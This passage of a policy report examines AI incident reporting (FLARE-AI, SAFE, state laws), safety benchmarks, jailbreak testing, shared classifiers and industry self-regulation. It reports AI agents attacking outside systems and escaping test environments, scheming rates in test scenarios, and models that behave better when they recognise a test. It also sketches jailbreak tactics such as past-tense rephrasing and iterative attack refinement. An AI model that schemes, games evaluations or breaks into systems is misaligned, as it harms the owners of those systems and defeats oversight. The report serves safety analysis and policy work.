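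FLARE-AI turns her answers into a file that other organisations' software can read. It suggests sending the report to the three developers, a coordinator such as CERT and an incident database, and she chooses which ones will receive it. The system then sends the report through a direct connection or an official email address, converting it to the recipient's format if necessary. Developers receive the full technical details, while databases receive only the information meant for the public. She can also download the file and send it herself, and FLARE-AI doesn't have to keep a copy.

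A researcher who files separately with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT would have to complete at least 30 required fields across four forms. With FLARE-AI she completes six, though recipients may ask follow-up questions. Each developer still has to test the prompt on its own model and decide what to do. FLARE-AI cannot make developers respond, and if they fix the flaw at different speeds, someone still has to set the publication date.

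### Easier reports and faster repairs

FLARE-AI is a working demonstration, according to MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, and several organisations have committed to receiving reports made through it. The study doesn't test whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports, quicker assessment or faster repairs. Security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found, and the team fixed the confusing wording and added the missing options they pointed out. This is good evidence that the form became easier to use, but no researchers used the existing forms for comparison.

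Easier reporting could slow repairs if developers don't hire more staff. Suppose a developer's team can check 100 reports a week and receives 80. If a simpler form doubles the number to 160, the backlog grows by 60 a week, and after five weeks a new report waits three weeks to be checked. Many of the extra reports might be duplicates. Security researchers in the consultation warned that reports with slightly different prompts could flood the system, and suggested using software to group similar ones.

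Longpre and colleagues also acknowledge that a collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers and that small developers may lack the staff to connect their systems. Some of the co-authors work at Hugging Face, CERT and Google, which would receive the reports. Their involvement makes adoption more likely but is another reason for an independent trial. The trial could assign reports at random to FLARE-AI or to the existing forms, then measure how many affected developers repaired each flaw and how long they took.

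### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

FLARE-AI is designed mainly for people outside the company at fault, whereas the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would collect accounts of incidents and near misses from the companies themselves. The Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance proposed SAFE on 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its models' intrusion at Hugging Face. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that four days before the proposal, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had attacked outside targets during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet.

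Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, published the draft. Members would report cases in which an AI system enters or exploits someone else's system without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it lacks permission. They would also report certain near misses, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

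A company would have to report an incident even if its agent meant no harm or believed it was in a simulation. This rule is sensible because the owner of the invaded system suffers the same damage whatever the agent intended or believed, and other companies need to know when an agent mistakes a real system for a simulation.

Members would have to preserve the evidence, including prompts, the agent's actions and the permissions it had. An Nvidia executive compared the software that surrounds an agent and records what it does to an aircraft's flight recorder. The draft sets these time limits:

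| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Notify affected organisations | As soon as possible |
| Notify customers of a credible data exposure | 72 hours |
| Send SAFE a confidential first report | Four business days |
| Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate | 30 days |
| Report on repairs | 90 days |

In return, SAFE would analyse the reports for failures that recur across companies and recommend ways to prevent them. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) adds that SAFE could publish tests, detection rules, model configurations and guidance on responding to incidents. A company that has never had an agent escape could then run a test based on another company's escape. Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because an agent that probes a boundary and fails to cross it never makes the news.

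Exceptions weaken the duty to publish within 30 days. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the duty is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", and a company facing a lawsuit could almost always cite one of these. SAFE also gives no legal protection to companies that disclose damaging details. Its backers are relying on the security industry's habit of sharing information, and an Nvidia security executive told Axios that there had been very little pushback. But companies that have already joined an alliance to promote sharing are unlikely to be a representative sample.

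In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents caused the incidents that prompted the proposal, had not joined the alliance when it appeared. SAFE concerns the security of AI systems and agents, so it would do little about other hazards short of catastrophe. Its categories fit a break-in by an agent well, but not a chatbot that writes fraudulent messages or encourages self-harm.

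### What the law requires

Joining SAFE is voluntary, but laws in California, New York and the EU impose reporting duties. The table lists the main duties.

| Law | Who must report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Frontier developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
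| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers covered by the act | The state's new oversight office | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Providers | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | Providers, with related duties for deployers | National authorities | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death and 2 for the gravest disruptions |

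Few less serious events are reported through the two American channels, because both states require reports only of critical safety incidents. The Hugging Face breach did not qualify as one in California. The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader and covers more events, but it does not include near misses.

SB 53 also creates a reporting channel for members of the public, as Wei and Heim (2026) note in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. Wei and Heim list China and South Korea as the only other places with reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI as of November 2025. China requires providers of generative AI to report illegal content to the government. This rule covers much smaller events than the American laws do, but illegal content in China includes political speech, so the rule is a poor model for protecting users.

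Reporting to an authority is also a slow way to warn other developers. California's office will publish an anonymised summary once a year, starting in 2027. If a developer reported a new kind of agent failure in February, its rivals might not learn about it from the state until the following January, and their own agents could fail in the same way before then.

Mandatory reporting can still prevent harm by making carelessness more expensive. Wei and Heim cite research finding that identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. But much depends on how the rules define a reportable breach. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies then failed to report cases in which thieves had also taken the decryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

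### Should lesser events stay voluntary?

The Frontier Model Forum would keep near misses and lower-severity incidents out of mandatory reporting. It argues that a very broad duty to report would produce so many reports that officials could miss the serious ones, and that companies would interpret vague criteria differently, so nobody could compare their figures. It adds that short deadlines lead to unreliable reports if companies are expected to have found the cause by then.

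The volume of reports could be large. In one hospital study cited by Wei and Heim, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. At that ratio, an authority receiving 50 reports of serious harm a year would also receive 15,000 reports of near misses. It would need trained staff to read them, but aviation handles far more reports than that. Deadlines are an easier problem, because a law can require a brief first report and let the company add its findings later, as the EU's rules for high-risk systems do.

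The more serious objection to the Forum's position is that voluntary channels miss developers who never join. xAI was outside the Forum when Grok produced its sexualised images. American railways have had a similar problem. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies (3%) took part in their confidential near-miss system, which is modelled on aviation's and also run by NASA, and some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. By contrast, one analysis estimated that mandatory reports from manufacturers make up 90% of the US drug regulator's central database.

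Wei and Heim explain that one channel rarely serves both learning and accountability. A company will not volunteer its mistakes to an agency that may fine it, but an agency that promises never to punish anyone cannot hold careless companies to account. They suggest that governments may need a separate system for each purpose. This supports the Forum's case for a protected voluntary channel, but it doesn't show that lesser events should be reported only there.

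A law could require every large developer to file a brief quarterly count of lesser events by type, and leave the detailed accounts to the voluntary channel. Officials would then at least know which developers had told them nothing. Developers would also need to report how much of their traffic they check, or the companies that check most thoroughly would again look worst.

### Aviation's near misses

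On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes how these events led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began operating in April 1976.

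The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others about things that went wrong. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, pays for the system, but NASA runs it and has no power to punish the people who report. A safety analyst reads every report and removes anything that could identify the sender. ASRS then alerts organisations that can correct the hazard, and publishes selected reports in an open database and a monthly newsletter.

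Aviation law gives people a reason to report. A regulation on the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* bars the agency from using the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes. Someone who reports a violation can also avoid the penalty even if the FAA learns of it another way. According to NASA, this applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not reveal that the person was unqualified, the person had no other violation in the previous five years, and they sent the report within ten days.

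The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has received more than 2.3 million reports and now generally gets over 10,000 a month. It has issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. This low ratio is consistent with a working system, because 50 similar reports may reveal a confusing procedure even if each one seems to describe an ordinary slip.

The evidence that ASRS prevents accidents is less direct. NASA says the programme considerably influenced the 1981 rule against unnecessary cockpit conversation during critical phases of flight, and contributed to collision-avoidance systems and better crew training. These changes could plausibly have saved lives, but NASA is describing its own programme and concedes that nobody can know how many accidents it prevented. Improvements in aircraft and training would probably have made flying safer even without ASRS. The strongest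 evidence is that people can learn from the reports. Wei and Heim cite research which found that they contained information unavailable from any other source.

### Why the model may not fit AI

SAFE is modelled on ASRS but lacks two of its main features, legal protection and a neutral public body. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, once reported to ASRS that he had entered restricted airspace after mishearing a controller. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, he writes that he trusted the system because NASA had no commercial interest in the outcome and no power to punish him. SAFE would be built around the participating organisations, with governments only as observers. Accascina wants reports to stay confidential but lessons to be public by default, because developers outside the alliance will otherwise repeat mistakes that its members already understand.

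A public body such as CAISI, the US government centre that tests AI models, could fill NASA's role fairly easily, since it has technical staff and no power to fine anyone. Legal protection would be harder to arrange. A pilot who reports a mistake risks a personal penalty, and waiving it does the public little harm. In AI, penalties would usually fall mainly on the company, and a similar waiver could shield it from action by a state attorney general. A reader who replied to Accascina's article doubted that lawmakers would offer such protection after the summer's escapes. California has since sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI had itself disclosed, and the lawsuit may discourage other companies from reporting incidents.

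Protecting individual employees might be more acceptable. An engineer could tell a neutral body about a near miss without fear of dismissal, while the company remained liable for any harm. But she would have more to fear than a pilot does, because so few people may know about a particular test that her employer could identify her even after the body removed her name. Labour unions, which help run another of the FAA's voluntary programmes, barely exist in the AI industry.

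Commercial rivalry is another obstacle to reporting. A useful report about an AI agent's escape may reveal how the company trains and tests its models, whereas an airline's report about a misleading approach to an airport gives away no trade secret. Developers already keep much of this information private, and Wei and Heim doubt that they would volunteer it.

Pilots also have a stronger reason to report, because a controller can see on radar when an aircraft has strayed. A pilot who says nothing may still face an investigation, which makes the waiver worth having. An AI company's logs are often the only record of what its agent did, so a company that says nothing may face no consequences. Break-ins are a partial exception because the victim can sometimes detect them, as Hugging Face did. But a failed attempt may leave no trace that outsiders would recognise, so the near misses that other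 developers most need to hear about are also the easiest to keep secret.

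## Common safety tests and shared safeguards

A warning or a flaw report is of little use to a developer with nobody to act on it. A company of ten people that fine-tunes an open-weight model into a chatbot may have no safety team, but it can still use tests and filters that others have developed. These shared tools could raise the lowest level of protection in the industry, which matters most where people blocked from misusing one model turn to the developer with the weakest safeguards.

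### How AILuminate works

MLCommons, a non-profit whose board includes companies and academics, runs AILuminate, a test of how chatbots respond to dangerous requests. Version 1.0 covers 12 hazards, most of them short of catastrophe (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). Fraud and hacking fall under non-violent crimes, and sharing intimate images without consent falls under sex-related crimes. Child sexual exploitation has its own category, as does suicide and self-harm.

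For each hazard, contractors wrote 1,000 practice prompts, which developers can obtain, and 1,000 that MLCommons keeps secret for the official test. Some prompts imitate a person who asks for harmful help outright, and others imitate someone who knows a few tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. None imitates an expert who studies the model's answers and adapts.

The official test therefore produces 12,000 answers, too many for people to read each time. A group of language models judges them instead, and people check a sample. To train the judges, MLCommons had three people label each answer in a set and used the majority label. It keeps the exact models secret because a developer could otherwise put the same judges inside its product and block any answer they flag. The product would then get a perfect score even where the judges were wrong.

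The grade depends on how a system's percentage of rule-breaking answers compares with that of a reference system. To set the reference, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, a size many people can run, and uses the worse of their two scores. The table is based on an assumed reference rate of 2%, or 240 rule-breaking answers out of 12,000.

| Grade | Rule | Bad answers allowed in this example |
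|---|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% of answers | 0–12 |
| Very Good | No more than half the reference rate | 13–120 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate | 121–359 |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times | 360–719 |
| Poor | 3 times or more | 720 or more |

A relative grade gets stricter as small models improve. If the reference fell to 120 bad answers, a chatbot that still gave 240 would drop from Good to Fair. This puts some pressure on companies to keep up. But "Good" means only that a product is about as safe as a small model that anyone can download, which is a modest standard for a frontier developer.

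It can also be a very low standard in absolute terms. A draft Chinese version, MLCommons' *General Purpose Ai Chat Benchmark 0.5 Zh Cn Practice Ensemble*, allows a system to give up to 89.5% bad answers on weapons of mass destruction and still be graded "Good", which implies that the reference system failed about 60% of those prompts. Part of that failure rate may come from judges marking acceptable answers as bad. A buyer who saw only the word "Good" would still be badly misled, so MLCommons should print the percentage beside every grade.

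Errors by the judges also push grades towards the middle. Ghosh and colleagues tuned the judges to miss as few bad answers as possible, so they condemn many acceptable ones. They point out that the reference system has the same bias, which reduces the effect on grades, but the effect doesn't disappear. Suppose the judges wrongly condemn 2% of good answers and never miss a bad one. A chatbot that gives bad answers 1% of the time would score 3%, and a reference with a true rate of 2% would score 4%. The ratio of the chatbot's rate to the reference's would rise from 0.5 to 0.75, and the chatbot would get Good instead of Very Good. A chatbot with a true rate of 6% would score 7.9% and get Fair instead of Poor. A perfectly safe one would score 2% and could never be Excellent.

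### Results in ordinary use and under attack

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, which reports results in English, rates four of 15 named systems Very Good, eight Good, two Fair, one Poor and none Excellent. The Very Good group includes Google's Gemma 2 9b, a small open model, as well as two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5. OpenAI's GPT-4o is rated Good. All of these models date from 2024 and their developers have since replaced them, so the grades are little help in choosing a chatbot today.

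Companies can also keep their models out of the results. The French results name three models, from xAI, Tencent and Nvidia, that qualified for testing but were left out because their providers forbid such tests or asked MLCommons to omit the results. Like other voluntary schemes, the test can therefore miss the developers that most need it. Absence doesn't prove that a company is careless, though, since the AILuminate paper's lead author works at Nvidia.

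A second test applies jailbreaks to the same kinds of request. In MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, 35 of 39 systems got a lower grade under attack than in ordinary use. Twenty-nine fell by one grade and six fell by two, five of them from Good to Poor. No system scored above Good under attack, a grade that means it gives bad answers to between 7.7% and 23.1% of prompts. This is weak protection against a fraudster, who can try several prompts in a minute.

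MLCommons withheld the names of all 39 systems because the test is a draft. A developer can learn its own result privately, but a small company choosing a model to build on can't use the results. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an independent comparison by the research group FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to break their safeguards reliably.

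The jailbreak test probably still understates what a determined attacker can do. Ghosh and colleagues describe a preliminary study in which the company PRISM Eval automatically improved its attack prompts after each attempt, raising their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Attacks that worked on one system often worked less well on another, so a fixed list will miss the ones best suited to a particular model.

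### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared the results with those of its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of the filters outside its models for the tests, so the results describe the models' trained behaviour rather than the protection customers had.

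To test for jailbreaks, OpenAI used 60 forbidden questions and about 20 disguises for each, such as translation or a code. The reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, resisted most attacks, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave in more often. Rephrasing a harmful request to ask how people had done the harmful act in the past was a simple disguise that worked on models from both companies, which is direct evidence that rival models share flaws.

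Both Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but when OpenAI's staff read the answers, they attributed most of the gap to mistakes by the automated judge, which had often failed answers for redirecting politely instead of refusing bluntly. This finding is more credible because OpenAI had no commercial reason to explain away a rival's lower score. It is also a reason for caution about any test that relies on automated judges and publishes only a grade.

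The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of difficult factual questions. The OpenAI reasoning models declined less often but made up more answers. Neither behavior is clearly safer, because a person with a medical question can be harmed by a false answer or by not getting one at all.

Deception was harder to compare. The safety organisation Apollo Research wrote the 13 test scenarios, in which an agent has conflicting goals. According to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*, every model's average scheming rate was below 25%. Reasoning models had both the highest and the lowest rates.

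Anthropic found no serious misalignment in any of the models, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with misuse more readily than o3. They sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). Anthropic's tests often ran over many turns of conversation. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic argued such scenarios can vary in too many ways for any single team to explore them all.

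The best argument for cross-testing is that a company's own testers tend to look where they have looked before. Cross-testing is less useful for ranking companies. OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions because it had developed some of its prompts by attacking its own models, so the prompts targeted those models' weaknesses and may have missed Claude's.

The two companies do not seem to have published a second exchange. Outside bodies have taken over some of the work, but they have run into problems. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI's models had tried to attack outside systems during tests by the security company Irregular, much as Anthropic's had. The test environment was connected to the internet so that the testers could see what the models could really do. A person familiar with the matter said the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. During British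 government tests, models took 19 actions to try to hack third parties. A common test for agents therefore needs common rules for containing them, including a rule on who checks the internet connection before the test begins.

### What a shared test can miss

AILuminate tests one prompt and one answer at a time, so it misses harm that builds up over months of conversation. Testers can simulate long conversations, but these simulations cost more to run and are harder to judge.

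The test also covers only what a chatbot writes. An agent can correctly describe a break-in as a crime and still carry one out when it has a password and a task to finish. MLCommons (2026) has drafted maturity levels for tests of agents, beginning with tests fit only for research. It plans to start with the kinds of agent closest to reaching the market.

A well-known test can measure the wrong thing even for text. AILuminate accepts medical or financial advice that carries a disclaimer, even if the advice is false. It also has no penalty for refusing harmless requests, so a chatbot that refused everything would be counted as giving no bad answers. Buyers therefore also need a test of how often the product refuses legitimate questions, such as those from a nurse asking about overdoses or a bank employee asking about fraud.

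Language is another gap. Ghosh and colleagues wrote the prompts and rules in American English, followed American norms, and let suppliers use machine translation, corrected by people, for other languages. This can miss local slang and insults. For a Hindi study, the Indian organisation Tattle instead worked with social workers, psychologists and journalists to write 1,000 prompts on hate and 1,000 on sex-related crimes.

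A model may also appear safe in a language only because it doesn't understand the request. OpenAI saw this when it translated attacks into little-used languages, and Ghosh and colleagues saw some open models pass image tests for the same reason. Such a model could become more dangerous as its language skills improve. Dialects matter too, since Stanford HAI reports that several leading models lost close to half their accuracy when a Slovenian reasoning test switched to a regional dialect. An automated judge with the same weakness would grade answers in that dialect unreliably.

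Finally, developers can train a model to pass the test without making it safer. MLCommons keeps reserve prompts, which it can swap in to check for this. It forbids changes that raise a score without a matching gain in safety, and can ban offenders permanently. But when testers send secret prompts to a model on its developer's servers, the developer could record them. Some models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave better than usual. The test is still useful, but these problems make a bad grade stronger evidence than a good one.

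Most models' scores on older tests are also now too close together to guide a buyer. On Stanford's HELM Safety, which combines five sets of questions, most models released in 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1. Such a test is still useful for improving the least safe models, because a developer whose model scores 0.63 learns that it is far behind.

A service that MLCommons announced in February 2026, with support from KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm, may be more useful for small developers. MLCommons (2026) plans to let developers run practice tests while they build a model and an official test before release, and to turn the result into a simple risk label. A bank or hospital could ask for the label before buying a model, which would give small developers a commercial reason to be tested. The label will help only if it shows the test date and the exact configuration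 tested, because a new instruction or a missing filter can change how a model behaves.

### A filter before and after the model

A small developer that finds a problem through testing then needs a way to fix it. The quickest fix is often a ready-made safety classifier. Several companies and institutes give theirs away, including Meta (Llama Guard), Google (ShieldGemma), Nvidia (Aegis) and the Allen Institute for AI (WildGuard).

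Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to write a message that claims to be from a bank. One check screens the request before it reaches the chatbot and can block it. If the request passes, a second check screens the chatbot's answer before the customer sees it. The second check matters because a disguised request can look harmless even when the answer is plainly fraudulent.

As with shared lists of suspicious accounts, checks produce many false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a company handles 1 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are attempts at fraud. It runs two checks, each of which catches 90% of the fraud attempts and wrongly flags 1% of the other requests, and their errors are independent.

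| Rule | Frauds blocked | Innocent requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that are fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the first check alone | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Block if either check objects | 990 | 19,880 | 5% |
| Block only if both object | 810 | 100 | 89% |

If the company uses one check that correctly clears 99% of innocent customers, it still blocks 11 of them for every fraudster it stops. Staff could review the 10,890 flagged requests, but at a minute each that would take about 180 hours a day. Requiring both checks to flag a request before blocking it avoids most of these false alarms, but lets through 190 frauds instead of 100. In practice the gain would be smaller, because two classifiers trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes.

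When a company runs two checks on each request, the right rule for combining them depends on the harm. For sexual images of children, it may reasonably block a request if either check flags it and accept many wrong refusals. For fraud, it will probably want to block only when both checks flag the request, and then watch for accounts that keep trying. Someone who rewords a request ten times has a 65% chance of getting past a single check that misses 10% of harmful requests, if each attempt is independent, so a classifier without account bans mostly stops people who give up easily.

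Some evidence suggests that filters help real products. In the AILuminate results, Mistral Large and Ministral 8B scored Fair on their own and Good with a filter on their output. That is an improvement of only one grade, and the test contains no innocent requests, so it can't measure how much the filter hindered ordinary users.

Sharing classifiers also spreads their faults. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, warns in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* that a foundation model that refuses political criticism can suppress such criticism in every product built on it. A popular classifier could do the same across competing models. If a hundred small companies installed it without changing the settings, one developer's view of what is offensive would apply to all their customers.

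### ROOST and the spread of free tools

A newer kind of classifier separates the software from the rules, so competitors can share the expensive part of a safeguard without first agreeing on what to refuse. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that reads a written policy along with the text it has to judge. A dating app and a school can use the same model with different policies, and each can change its policy without retraining the model. Someone still has to write a good policy, and the model is slower and costs more to run than a small classifier.

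OpenAI developed it with ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit that launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its founding partners included Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox, and it began with about $27 million for its first four years. ROOST maintains free software for the work around a classifier, which small companies often lack. Osprey, which Discord originally built, lets staff write rules that detect suspicious patterns across accounts. Coop lets reviewers examine reported material and record decisions.

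Bluesky, a smaller social network than Discord, has built on Osprey, so at least one tool has moved from a large company to a smaller one. This is modest evidence of adoption, and it comes from the social media industry. Download counts would be a poor measure of adoption by AI developers, because a researcher who tries a classifier once counts the same as a company that runs it on every message. ROOST could learn more by asking companies which tools they use in live products, what share of their traffic the tools cover, and how many mistakes they find.

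### Cleaning the training data

Anyone running an open-weight model can easily leave out its classifiers. Filtering the training data is harder to undo, because the model would have to learn the missing material from scratch. In April 2024, ten companies agreed to child-safety principles drawn up by the non-profits Thorn and All Tech Is Human. They included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI, Stability AI and the model host Civitai. The companies promised to remove child abuse material from training data and to keep images of children separate from adult sexual content, since a model trained on both can combine them.

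In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found more than 1,000 confirmed abuse images through LAION-5B, a public list of links to billions of pictures that developers had used to train image generators. LAION, the German non-profit behind the list, withdrew it and published a cleaned version in August 2024 with 2,236 links removed. Every developer who uses the new list benefits from the cleanup without having to search for the material, which would be distressing and legally risky.

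One correction to a common source can protect many developers. But the correction came after the first list had been public for well over a year, and models trained on that list are still in circulation. Outsiders mostly have to trust what companies say about their own training data, because few companies publish enough about it to check.

### Cost, knowledge or incentive?

Developers could have prevented many recent incidents with methods that already existed. When Grok was generating images of strangers undressed in early 2026, several rival chatbots were refusing the same requests. Preventing the escapes from test environments depended more on closing an internet connection than on a scientific advance. If the methods exist and some are free, lack of technology can't be the main obstacle to preventing such incidents.

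In a survey reported by Stanford HAI, organisations named lack of knowledge (59%), limited budgets (48%) and uncertainty about regulation (41%) as the main obstacles to responsible AI practices. Free tools and common tests address the first two. But managers are far more likely to report that their company lacks knowledge than that it doesn't want to lose customers, so the survey probably understates how often companies have too little reason to act.

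The obstacle also differs between companies. A ten-person start-up may plausibly lack the money or knowledge to build a filter, and a free classifier with sensible default settings could change what it does within days. xAI could afford to train a frontier model and had competitors' products to copy from, so neither explanation is believable in its case. An undressing site would not want even a free filter, because its business is producing the images that the filter would block.

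An experiment could partly answer whether free tools are enough to get small developers to adopt safeguards. Suppose a funder offered 100 of them a classifier, free computing power to run it and an engineer to install it. If 80 accepted, cost and lack of knowledge had been holding most of them back. The other 20 developers' refusal might be more informative than the reasons they gave for it.

### When a developer will not cooperate

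When a developer doesn't want to act, companies that serve it can sometimes act without its agreement if their contracts let them stop serving it.

| Who | What it can do | What escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Model host | Remove a model | Copies that people have already downloaded |
| Cloud provider | Stop running a model or a site | Models on private computers, or with another provider |
| App store | Remove an app | The same service on a website |
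| Payment firm | Stop card payments | Free tools and other ways to pay |

The website Civitai signed the child-safety principles and banned sexual images of real people, but it still hosted small add-ons that make an image generator reproduce a particular person. Anyone could download these add-ons and use them at home to make sexual images of that person. In 2025, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted almost 35,000 such add-ons, most of them on Civitai. People had downloaded them nearly 15 million times, and 96% of the add-ons depicted women.

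In May 2025, Civitai's card processor withdrew over the site's explicit AI-generated content. Later that month Civitai banned all models of real people, which years of criticism had not led it to do. It said prospective payment partners required the ban. New laws on intimate images were also a factor.

The ban covered harmless portraits as well as abusive ones, and Civitai had already restricted some legal adult material to satisfy payment firms. Artists who had broken no law had nobody to appeal to, because their contract was with Civitai and the demand came from a company they had never dealt with. A payment firm earns small fees from such a site and risks a scandal by staying, so it tends to leave or demand more than the law requires.

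Users also organised to re-upload the banned models to Hugging Face, where 404 Media found more than 5,000 of them in July 2025. That is about one in seven if the Oxford count fairly reflects what Civitai had held, so the ban may well have made most of them harder to find. However, the two counts used different methods, and nobody can tell how many models people kept on their own computers.

Hosts and payment firms are most useful against services that need to be easy to find and pay for. They would do better to publish their rules, give advance notice, allow appeals, and remove particular models rather than whole categories. That would take longer, which is a serious drawback when a site is producing thousands of abusive images a day.

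### Defence downstream of the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that developers' safeguards receive too much attention. In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), they argue that whether an output is harmful usually depends on context that the model doesn't have. A request for a persuasive email to a bank's customers doesn't show whether the sender is the bank. The email becomes fraudulent because of the link someone adds later and the address it is sent from. Making the model refuse such requests would hurt marketing staff and barely slow a criminal, who can ask for the same text in innocent words.

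They conclude that the main defences belong where the attack happens. An email service can see the link and thousands of identical messages, and a bank can delay an unusual payment. These defences work whether a person or a model wrote the message, even if it was a downloaded model without safeguards. They also don't depend on persuading every developer to cooperate, which is a major advantage as capabilities spread.

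The argument is strong for fraud, but it depends on the model and its developer having the same information. A model receives one request, while the developer can see that 40 new accounts sent nearly identical requests within an hour. That pattern provides context before any victim receives a message. The argument is therefore stronger against trained refusals than against monitoring, account bans and the sharing of warnings.

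Some harms are hard to stop downstream of the AI system. A sexualised image of a classmate does harm as soon as its maker shows it to anyone, and moderators don't see private messages. When a chatbot encourages a lonely user to harm himself, the conversation itself is harmful, and no bank or email filter can intervene. Relying on downstream defences also shifts the burden from the companies that sell AI to hospitals, schools and banks, some of which are slow to improve their defences and had no say in the release.

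When developers and downstream services both block misuse, their effects multiply. Suppose criminals attempt 100,000 fraudulent messages, developers block half, and email services and banks stop 80% of the rest. Then 10,000 succeed, compared with 20,000 if developers did nothing. Email services and banks could achieve the same reduction without developers by stopping 90% instead of 80%. If criminals moved every blocked request to another model, only the downstream defences would still reduce fraud. An extra dollar therefore probably prevents more fraud at the bank than at the tenth-largest developer. For image abuse and vulnerable users, the companies that build, host and sell the product have to provide most of the protection.

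## Industry standards bodies: membership, enforcement and competition law

Free tests and filters help developers that want to use them. To influence the others, an industry can try self-regulation, in which companies set rules through a common body, check whether members follow them and penalise those that don't. The term is also used loosely for trade associations that have a code of conduct but don't check compliance. A much stricter example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers and can bar them from the business for life.

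Experience in other industries suggests that self-regulation works under four conditions:

1. Members share a reputation, so one company's failure costs the others money or trust.
2. Inspectors can find out what a member would rather hide.
3. Expulsion hurts.
4. The state stands behind the body and can act if it fails.

Whether a penalty deters violations depends on both its size and the chance of being caught. Suppose a developer saves $20 million a year by leaving out a safeguard, inspectors catch such omissions 30% of the time, and the fine is $10 million. The expected fine is only $3 million, so a developer that considers only money will leave the safeguard out. To deter it, the fine or the sales lost through expulsion would have to exceed about $67 million.

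### Chemicals, nuclear power and stockbroking

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. The American industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, accidents and relations with neighbours that every member had to adopt. Members reported their own progress. For its first decade the programme had no compulsory outside inspection and, in practice, no penalties.

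In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results by following more than 3,500 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared them with those of similar-sized plants in the same line of business. Firms with relatively dirty records were more likely to join. After joining, firms improved no faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly.

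Firms that join such a programme may differ from other firms in ways that also affect their pollution. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in 2013 and still found that members' plants polluted about 16% more than comparable plants. But in a companion study they found that Responsible Care had cut members' accidents by roughly two-thirds, plausibly because an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, whereas routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Similarly, an escaped AI agent embarrasses its developer, whereas fraud harms a stranger who may never learn which model wrote the message. An AI body without penalties would therefore probably do more to prevent escapes than to prevent fraud.

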